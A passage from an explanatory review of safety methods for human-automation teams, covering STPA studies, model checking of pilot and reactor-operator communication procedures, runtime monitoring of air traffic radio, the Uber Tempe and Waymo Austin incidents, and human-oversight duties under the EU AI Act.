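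The US military wants AI-controlled aircraft to fly as wingmen to human pilots. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, used Johnson's extension to study how they should coordinate in air combat. Pennington identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and derived 83 design considerations from them. Johnson supervised this work and co-authored the journal article that followed, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), in the January 2026 volume of *Safety Science*. As in the earlier case studies, someone close to the method was involved in testing it.

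In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, a Norwegian group (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied the extension to people flying real drones. They studied a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where operators controlled up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks to the drones and monitored them, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers used voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and concentrated on two flight sessions on 1 February 2024, one interrupted by high gusts and the other held under low cloud.

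Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. A fixed chart of roles would not reveal this mismatch in authority, because the chart is correct both before and after the switch. Automatic announcements such as "new detection" were useful, but they sometimes came so often that operators missed other cues or responded late. Operators were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue a task. The drones' own fallback procedures worked reliably when the link failed or a battery ran low.

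Stensrud and colleagues recommended making the interface show more clearly who has command authority and what each task's status is, filtering the alerts, and training operators in more varied scenarios. These are sensible responses to what they saw. But the analysis did not predict the coordination problems. It was done because observers had already noticed them on the course. The paper also concludes that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity of authority, but it reports no measurements from before and after the changes.

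### What the analysis costs and what it leaves out

Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours of modelling for the AI wingman study, or about 11 minutes for each of the 290 scenarios and causal factors. That is little compared with the work of designing an aircraft, but it excludes the time needed to learn the method. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Introduction* that proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, and that people also need practice with a qualified instructor.

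Pennington and colleagues found that the later steps needed more creativity and more knowledge of the system than the first. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find what is missing. Kopeikin's tables also help reviewers find gaps in the third step, because they can see at once whether an analyst has left a row blank. Neither method shows whether the analyst has thought of the right circumstances.

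*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to help complete an analysis and trace its results. Such software may reduce the work, but if the model tends to overlook the same circumstances as the analyst, it is not an independent check on the analyst.

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others did and many more, at much lower cost. They also report cases where the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not heard about, and only STPA found its cause. These cases are the most persuasive evidence, because hindsight could not have guided the analysts. But the handbook does not describe the trials in enough detail for a reader to judge them, and Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method. Comparing the number of scenarios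 also favours whichever method produces the longest list. The count of 290 would be stronger evidence if someone had checked how many of those scenarios could really occur.

STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do, so a probability for them can be misleading. THERP's dependence values support their argument. Robertson, in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), adds that estimating the probability of a component failing is different from preventing a hazard.

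Someone with 83 design considerations and a limited budget has to decide which to deal with first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority funded, proposes a way to rank unsafe commands and applies it to electric air taxis. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) adapts the US military's risk matrix, which combines severity with probability, by replacing probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards.

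That substitute can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose two scenarios would do equal harm. The first arises once in a million flights and has a safeguard that works half the time, so it causes harm once in two million flights. The second arises once in a hundred flights and has a safeguard that works 99% of the time, so it causes harm once in 10,000. Judged by safeguards alone, the first looks far worse, although the second causes harm 200 times as often. Even a rough estimate of how often each scenario arises would correct this, and operators' records can often supply one.

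STPA also cannot show whether the steps people follow can produce a dangerous combination. Leveson and Thomas point out that a control structure is not an executable model, so an analyst cannot run it to see what happens. The analyst may identify "neither brakes" as a hazard without knowing whether any sequence of ordinary actions leads to it. To find out, someone has to write the procedure as exact rules and have software search every sequence the rules allow.

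## Checking shared procedures with a model checker

A model checker is a program that searches every sequence of steps a procedure allows to see whether any leads to a bad result. Engineers first used model checkers on computer hardware and software, and researchers have since applied them to procedures that people carry out together.

The case of the two carers is small enough to search by hand. Suppose both may be at the bedside at once. As before, each looks at the chart, gives the tablet if the box is empty, and then ticks the box. The model only has to record how far each carer has got, so a state is a combination of their two positions in the procedure. Starting from the state in which neither has looked, the checker tries each carer's next step, records the resulting states, and repeats this from every new state until it finds no more, which gives 18 states in total.

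The analyst also has to write down what should be true, known as the property. Here the property is that the patient never has more than one tablet, and four of the 18 states violate it. The checker reports a counterexample, a list of steps that leads to a violation. In this case, the first carer looks at the chart, the second looks at it, the first gives a tablet, and the second gives another. Both carers followed the procedure, and the chart was correct when each looked at it.

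Now suppose that each dose comes with one card, and a carer must take the card before giving the tablet. Only one person can take it, so looking and claiming the task become a single step. This model has nine states, and the patient doesn't get two tablets in any of them. Because the search covered every state, this is a proof, though only about the model.

A procedure in which nobody ever gave a tablet would pass the same test, so the analyst also checks that the patient eventually gets a tablet. The card procedure passes this second check if carers always finish what they start, but fails if the analyst allows for one forgotten step. The first carer can take the card and forget the tablet, and the second carer then finds no card and gives no tablet.

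Analysts write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so the two properties are G(tablets ≤ 1) and F(tablets = 1). The most common version, linear temporal logic, describes the order of events but not how long they take.

### Recording what each person heard

Most real procedures need a richer notation than the carers' procedure does. Bass, Bolton and colleagues (2011) introduced one, the Enhanced Operator Function Model with Communications (EOFMC), in *Toward a Multi-method Approach to Formalizing Human-automation Interaction and Human-human Communications*.

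EOFMC describes a task as a tree. A goal, such as changing an aircraft's heading, branches into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as turning a knob. At each branch a rule fixes how the parts fit together, for instance that people do all of them in order, or exactly one. An activity is ready, under way or done, and up to three conditions control how it moves between these:

- The precondition must be true before the activity can start.
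- The repeat condition determines when people must do it again.
- The completion condition is true once the activity has achieved its purpose.

For example, a controller and a flight crew repeat their exchange if the controller hears back a different heading from the one intended.

A task can belong to one person or several, and the notation lists who takes part in each activity of a shared task. When someone speaks, the model copies the message into a separate variable for each listener, which represents that person's memory. If a controller gives two pilots a heading, the model can therefore hold three versions of it: the one the controller meant and the one each pilot heard. Software then translates the whole description into the input language of the SAL model checker.

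### Adding mistakes

A procedure should also still work when people make some mistakes. In *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, Bolton (2015) had the translation software add faulty versions of every message. In these versions, the speaker may give any possible value instead of the right one, and each listener may hear any possible value, whatever the speaker said.

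Bolton's model has only four headings, one correct and three wrong, enough for three people to each have a different wrong one. A message from the controller to two pilots has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible outcomes. One is correct, and each of the other 63 counts as a single miscommunication, even if both pilots mishear. The analyst sets a maximum number of miscommunications, and the checker searches every way that up to that many could occur.

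*Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (Bolton and Bass, 2013) had already applied a similar method to slips, which are mistakes caused by lapses of attention. A slip occurs when a person fails to attend to one of the three conditions. The person may then omit an activity, stop it too soon, repeat it needlessly, or start it when it is not called for. Again, the analyst sets a maximum number of slips. Omitting a whole activity, such as confirming a reading with a colleague, counts as one slip. An earlier method generated errors one action at a time, so it needed a much higher maximum to omit the same activity.

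With both methods the analyst doesn't have to guess which mistake will matter.

### Three versions of a heading change

Bolton tried the method on a generic procedure for changing an aircraft's heading. One pilot flies, while the other monitors and talks to the controller. The flying pilot dials the new heading into a window on the control panel and then presses a button to engage it. The main property is

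G(change finished → heading in the window = heading the controller meant).

Bolton also checked that the crew always finish the change, for the same reason that the carers' procedure needed a second property.

In the first version, the controller gives the heading and the monitoring pilot reads it back. If the controller hears a wrong number, the two start again. The flying pilot then dials the heading, and the monitoring pilot points at the window and reads out the number. If the number matches what the flying pilot heard from the controller, the flying pilot engages the heading.

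The procedure works if there are no miscommunications, but a single one can make it fail. In the model checker's counterexample, the flying pilot misheard the heading the controller gave. The monitoring pilot heard it correctly and read it back, so the controller was satisfied. The flying pilot then dialled the wrong heading, and the monitoring pilot read it out from the window. The flying pilot engaged it because it matched the heading they remembered.

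The two pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. The monitoring pilot knew the right heading while reading out the wrong one, and the flying pilot had heard the correct readback. But the procedure did not require either of them to compare the two headings. The only check in the cockpit compared the window with the flying pilot's memory, the source of the mistake.

In the second version, the flying pilot dials the heading before the readback. If the window doesn't match what the monitoring pilot heard, the monitoring pilot asks the controller to repeat the heading. Otherwise the monitoring pilot reads back the number in the window, and the flying pilot engages it only after the controller has heard the right heading. This procedure withstands any single miscommunication, but it can fail after two, if both pilots hear the same wrong heading and the controller then mishears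 their readback as the right one.

The third version adds another message, in which the controller repeats the intended heading after the readback and the pilots compare it with the window. If the pilots have heard different headings, they choose one and rely on the later messages to correct a wrong choice. Bolton acknowledges that crews don't currently work this way. This version fails only after three miscommunications: both pilots mishear the heading, the controller mishears the readback, and the pilots mishear the repeated heading in the same way as before.

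| Version | Radio messages if nothing goes wrong | Miscommunications it withstands | States searched in the run that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 75,450 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 131,614 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 262,423 |

The second version is a clear improvement because it is safer and needs no extra messages when all goes well. The third takes up radio time, which Bolton recognises as a drawback for busy crews and controllers. The model covers one aircraft and has no clock, so it can't show how serious this drawback is. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew had to wait for a free frequency before they could report their descent.

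Each of these searches took less than three seconds. But allowing one more miscommunication multiplied the number of states by about five to eight, depending on the version.

### Two operators and a broken tube

In a pressurised-water reactor, radioactive water from the core flows through thin tubes in the steam generators and heats the water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and may escape into the environment, and the loss of coolant can damage the core. In *Properties for formally assessing the performance level of human-human collaborative procedures*, Pan and Bolton (2016) modelled how two control-room operators in a Chinese plant decide whether an alarm means that a tube has broken.

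The operators first check whether radioactivity is more than 100 times its normal level. If so, they check whether the water levels in any two of the three steam generators differ by more than 10%, whether the water flows into any two differ by more than 20,000 kg an hour, and whether at least one radioactivity reading is above normal. They start the emergency procedure for a broken tube only if all these signs are present.

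The lead operator works through the checks and tells the second operator each conclusion. The second operator looks at the instruments and answers "agree" or "disagree". If the answer is "disagree", the lead operator reconsiders.

Bolton's heading-change study could only show whether a procedure passed or failed. Pan and Bolton instead ranked the possible outcomes and checked how good an outcome each procedure could guarantee.

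| Level | Worst outcome that can occur |
|---|---|
| I | Both operators reach the correct final conclusion and agree on every step |
| II | Both reach the correct final conclusion but differ on a step along the way |
| III | Only the lead operator reaches the correct final conclusion |
| IV | Only the second operator reaches it |
| V | Both are wrong, but in different ways |
| VI | Both are wrong in the same way |

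Level III is better than level IV because the lead operator directs the response. Level V is better than level VI because two operators who disagree may still discover that something is wrong. Level VI allows every outcome, so it guarantees nothing.

Pan and Bolton also tested a procedure in which the second operator states a conclusion instead of answering "agree" or "disagree". The lead operator then compares the two conclusions.

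| Slips allowed | Miscommunications allowed | Level with "agree" or "disagree" | Level with a stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | I | I |
| 0 | 1 | III | II |
| 0 | 2, 3 or 4 | III | III |
| 1 | 0 | III | III |
| 1 | 1 | VI | VI |
| 2 | 0 | VI | VI |

"Agree" is a weak reply because it doesn't indicate what the person is agreeing with. In one counterexample, the lead operator correctly announced that the alarm called for a different procedure. The second operator misheard this as a statement about the flow of water, found it true, and agreed. The lead operator moved on, unaware that his colleague had never reached the final conclusion.

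With the second procedure, the same mishearing produced a reply about the flow of water, which didn't match what the lead operator had said. He rechecked and repeated his conclusion, and the second operator then heard it. The synthesis step in I-PASS relies on the same principle. The second procedure can still fail if there is another miscommunication, because the lead operator may mishear the reply as his own conclusion. Stating the conclusion therefore improved the guarantee in only one row of the table.

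One slip and one miscommunication together could lead both operators to the same wrong conclusion. One slip alone never led the lead operator to a wrong conclusion. Neither did up to four miscommunications without a slip, probably because he reads the instruments himself and a misheard reply can at worst make him check again.

In the counterexample for the first procedure, a tube had broken, but the lead operator wrongly concluded that radioactivity was not far above normal. The second operator misheard this as a statement that the water flows differed, which was true, and agreed. The lead operator then decided against the emergency procedure. The second operator had not checked everything needed to reject that decision, so he agreed again. If Pan and Bolton had tested miscommunications and single slips separately, both procedures would have looked much safer than they are.

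The searches were far larger than for the heading change. The first procedure had nearly nine billion states with no errors allowed and 58 trillion with four miscommunications, which took 56 minutes to search. SAL can search this many because it represents large sets of states with logical formulas instead of listing each one. Even so, each additional miscommunication made the search take roughly five times as long. At that rate, a search that allowed ten would take more than a year.

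Pan and Bolton think the first procedure would very likely stay at level III however many miscommunications they allowed. This is plausible because the lead operator reads the instruments himself, but their search proves it only for up to four miscommunications.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof of this kind covers only the errors included in the model. Bolton's model includes messages that are wrong but not messages that get lost, which he lists as future work. This is a serious omission, because in many communication failures the message never arrives. In Houston, for example, notices of positive stool tests never reached the patients' doctors.

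Bolton, Molinaro and Houser later generated errors from the task-based taxonomy, which also includes delayed actions. But a delay in such a model changes only the order of events, so the model can't be used to check whether a warning arrives in time.

The number of errors a procedure withstands is also a poor guide to how often it will fail. The checker treats all miscommunications alike, although a pilot is much more likely to mishear a heading as a similar-sounding one. It also doesn't account for dependence between errors. Suppose both pilots mishear the controller in the same way once in 100 heading changes. If the controller independently mishears 1% of wrong readbacks as correct, the second version of the procedure fails once in 10,000 changes. But controllers expect to hear the heading they have just given. With what THERP calls high dependence, the controller would miss about half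 of these wrong readbacks, and the procedure would fail about once in 200 changes, even though the proof that it withstands one miscommunication is the same.

Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, added probabilities of human error and used model checkers that calculate how likely an outcome is. They took the probabilities from CREAM, a method for estimating human error rates, and demonstrated the approach on a cash machine. The results are only as accurate as those rates. Bolton and colleagues note that different versions of CREAM have given inconsistent predictions, and they used a revised version meant to fix this.

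Few other researchers have tried to include probabilities. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) compared 12 groups of formal models of people, and only the models by Bolton and colleagues could calculate probabilities. None of the 12 groups came with integrated tools for building and checking a model.

The people in these models also lack initiative. A real monitoring pilot who read out a wrong heading might well point out the error, even if the procedure didn't require it. Real people also improvise, which can introduce errors that the model doesn't contain. Neither the heading-change study nor the steam-generator study compared its counterexamples with mistakes that real crews had made. Model checking is therefore more convincing for comparing two versions of a procedure, or for finding an easy improvement such as dialling the heading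 before the readback, than for predicting how safe either version will be.

### Newer models and live monitoring

Some recent studies model a wider range of behaviour. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a model of a pilot working with an automated system that recommends which sensors to use. The model includes a case in which the pilot doesn't give the feedback the system expects, so analysts can test what happens when a reply is missing.

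Sandu, Borgo and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)*, adapted a technique for analysing security procedures to surgical teams. They alter the model of an operation to represent variants of the procedure and mistakes by team members, then use software to search for violations of the intended properties. Surgeons often know the procedure without having it in writing, so the analyst has to get it written down first.

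A hazard analysis such as STPA can supply the properties to check. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) starts from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed and turns the results into formal requirements.

Runtime monitors also use temporal logic, but they check what people do as they work. A monitor examines one real sequence of events, so it can't show that a procedure is safe, but it doesn't depend on an analyst's list of possible errors. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) built one for the radio conversations between controllers and pilots. Speech recognition transcribes each message, a language model converts it into a standard form, and the monitor combines it with tracking data from the aircraft.

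Their formulas can include deadlines. For an instruction to descend, one of them is

G(instruction → F≤30 matching readback),

which means that the pilot must repeat the instruction correctly within 30 seconds. Until then the monitor treats the readback as pending. After 30 seconds without one, it reports a violation. The deadline makes it possible to tell a late or missing reply from one that is still on its way, which the heading-change model can't do.

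Luvini and colleagues tested the monitor on the busiest hour of each of three days at an airport near Pittsburgh. They had already identified 12 violations by hand, mostly involving readbacks. Based on their reported accuracy figures, the best version found 11 of the 12 and raised three false alarms. The faster version, which they consider suitable for live use, found eight and raised six false alarms, so a controller using it would have received almost as many false alarms as real ones. Twelve violations are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

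They also reconstructed the Überlingen collision from the BFU's report. Thirty-one seconds before the collision, their monitor detected that the Tupolev was descending against a TCAS climb order. Two seconds later, it detected that the controller had told the crew to descend while that order was in force. The monitor had information about the TCAS orders that the controller lacked, and it applied today's rule that TCAS takes priority.

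An alarm 31 seconds before the collision might have given the controller time to correct his instruction, but nobody in the Zurich control room noticed an audible alert that sounded one second earlier. Luvini and colleagues recognise that they still need to study how controllers would use the monitor and respond to its alarms during busy periods.

Developers are applying the same methods to software agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant way to specify what these agents must do. One example rule forbids an agent from accessing data unless it has been authenticated, and another requires a check immediately after every tool use. Because an agent can respond differently to the same request, some rules have to state a minimum probability instead of a certainty. *TraceFix* (2026) uses counterexamples from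 a model checker to repair the procedures that several agents use to coordinate.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language for specifying which agent sends what to whom. Developers can use it to prove, before running the agents, that they will not deadlock, with each agent waiting for another. The proof does not cover whether the content of the messages is correct or whether the agents complete the task.

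## Dividing the supervision of an automated system among people and organisations

A procedure that passes a model checker can still fail if someone stops doing their part. This is most likely when their part is to watch a machine that nearly always works. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle operator, an employee who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

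Supervising an automated car involves noticing that something is wrong, intervening, and answering for the result. In Tempe, Uber's engineers, the operator, her managers and two levels of government each had part of this responsibility. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It also lists contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

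### A duty to watch without an alert

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
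| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow gently, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and they encountered them routinely.

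Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. But the car did not alert her when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded the alert, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

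An earlier alert, given as soon as the software detected an emergency, might have reduced the speed of the impact but would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator therefore had to watch the road as closely as if she were driving, even though she had almost nothing to do.

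Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misidentified something. An operator who followed this rule had to let the car handle most hazards itself, and had very little time to recognise when it would not.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber therefore disabled Volvo's safety features, but its own software did not fully replace them.

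When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. But a research organisation that recreated the crash on a closed course also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had fixed the incompatibility by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.

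Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators. One monitored the road from the driver's seat, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, gave both jobs to one person, and used the freed staff to run more cars. That person sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

The second operator Uber removed from each car had mainly watched a laptop, but would probably have noticed a colleague watching television. Uber may not have realised how much it relied on such colleagues. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. With one person in each car, nobody else was there to make a report. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed this operator's videos before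 the crash.

Uber had reason to check whether its operators were watching the road, because in the 11 months to February 2018 it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones. The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and people monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it seems, as they do with a human partner. Earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

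Government supervision also had a gap. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. A test car whose software drives while a person watches does not fit neatly into either category. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers had permits to test in California alone. Arizona had no process for reviewing a developer's safety plans before testing began. Neither the federal government nor Arizona had asked Uber how it would keep a lone operator attentive.

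### Asking a remote assistant

In unclear situations, a driverless taxi's software can send a question to a remote assistant, who usually gives advice and does not drive. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

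These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But unlike the car in Tempe, this one requested help while stopped, with plenty of time for an answer. It might have stayed stopped without the assistant's answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on seven companies' replies to questions he sent in February 2026. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when a remote assistant suggests driving into an obstacle the sensors can see, but much less so when the software has requested advice because it cannot interpret what the sensors see, as seems to have happened in Austin. A safer rule might let a stopped car move off only if the assistant's answer agrees with some other evidence, such as a school bus's stop arms folding away. Cars would then sometimes wait, and block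 traffic, longer than necessary.

Markey's office focuses largely on communication delays and on Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up half of the company's remote assistance staff and don't need a US driving licence. These concerns are reasonable but don't readily explain the Austin case. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's average delay, 150 milliseconds each way within the United States and 250 milliseconds overseas, makes little difference to a stationary car. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

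All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether the assistants are accurate enough. If a fleet sent its assistants 1,000 questions a day about possible school buses and they answered 99.9% correctly, they would still get one wrong each day.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. According to its description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo said all the affected cars had the new software by mid-November 2025. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles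 to investigate whether the fix was adequate.

A person gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident, which suggests one way a software fix could fall short. The school district, whose buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, documented 19 violations in Austin. It has no authority over Waymo's cars, but the federal agencies relied partly on its reports.

### How much the person can change

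People use "human in the loop" for anything from a stop button to a long collaboration. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. They treat the person as an oracle, a source the program can consult for answers it cannot work out itself. A "real query" is a point where the person's answer can change which results are possible.

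| Arrangement | Real queries | Example: planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the process | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, and its answer is the final result | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | The driver and the program settle destinations, times and stops together |

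Let *x* be the starting information, *g* the program's calculation and *f* the person's judgement. In trivial monitoring, the result is *g*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops the process. In endpoint action, it is *f*(*g*(*x*)), which computer scientists call a many-one reduction. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program's next question can depend on the person's previous answers, so no single formula of this kind covers it.

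The distinction helps expose token oversight. A bank employee who can only approve or halt a loan decision can't correct it, even if their job description includes doing so. But the distinction doesn't capture how hard the person's task is. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options. The two are mathematically equivalent, but nobody can choose sensibly from more than a million options.

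The classification also treats an intervention the same way whether or not the program prompted it. The Tempe operator could change the car's course at any moment, so she counts as heavily involved, although the car gave her no useful prompt. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that the difference between prompted and unprompted intervention matters for safety.

They therefore add a list of failures, in five categories. Tempe provides an example of each:

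- Machine: the software kept misclassifying the pedestrian.
- Process and workflow: the delay began without an alert.
- Human–machine interface: a lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, though she was not using it just before the crash.
- Human: the operator watched her phone.
- Outside circumstances: neither government required a plan for keeping operators attentive.

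The list works better as a set of prompts for designers than as a way to identify the cause of an accident, because all five items can be present in a single case even if some of them did not contribute to the crash.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning legal responsibility for it. Each real query shows people part of what the program is doing, so frequent queries break one large opaque calculation into several smaller ones. But the result then depends on many contributions from both the people and the program, which makes it harder to tell which one caused any harm. When a person makes a single choice at the end, it is easy to identify who chose but much harder to explain why the program offered those options.

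The tension is real, but it does not seem unavoidable. Its severity depends on what the system records and what the law requires someone to prove. In Austin, the car sent a question to a person partway through its task, and investigators could still establish the exact question, the answer and what the car did next. A similar log of a conversation with hundreds of exchanges would be much harder to interpret.

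### When a supervisor can do the job

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the supervisor can change what the system does or limit its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
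- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

The Austin assistant had causal power, since the answer set the car moving, but evidently lacked an accurate picture of the bus. The Tempe operator had working brakes and a clear view of the road, but her self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues count it as a failure of self-control when overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Deciding to stream a television show is different from letting one's mind wander, but the NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had set up a job in which such lapses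 were likely, but rarely checked for them.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. So to make a person responsible, an organisation has to give them the power, information and working conditions that the duty requires, not just put their name on a form.

When organisations don't do this, a human operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what the machine did. Chiodo and colleagues add that this may allow a faulty system to stay in use. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart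 and colleagues similarly accuse much current work on AI safety of "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and users.

One reply is that a named person is still needed, because machines cannot be held accountable for outcomes, and when nobody in particular has the duty to act, each person can leave it to the others. Even Chiodo and colleagues, who share Elish's concern, consider the power to stop a process crucial to safety. Removing the operator from the Tempe car would not have protected the woman any better.

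This reply is right about the need for a named supervisor, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the harm. The operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking if she had been watching the road, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber chose to rely on one person, disabled the car's other defences and seldom checked whether she was watching. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal law therefore dealt only with the last person who could have prevented the death, which is close to the pattern Elish describes.

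### Provider and deployer under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the supervision of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, such as a company that buys software to rank job applicants, uses the system.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The provider can build measures for this into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system,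 and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The Act nearly covers the first three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, and it places these duties on organisations, not on the individual supervisor. It is weakest where responsibility is divided between the provider and the deployer. A provider might design a system to pause for one second so that an attentive person can take over, and a deployer might then halve the number of people watching. The deployer has not altered the system but has removed something the design relied on. Article 26 helps only if the provider has written its staffing assumptions into the instructions. In Tempe, a single company made both decisions and still overlooked the connection between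 them.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm.

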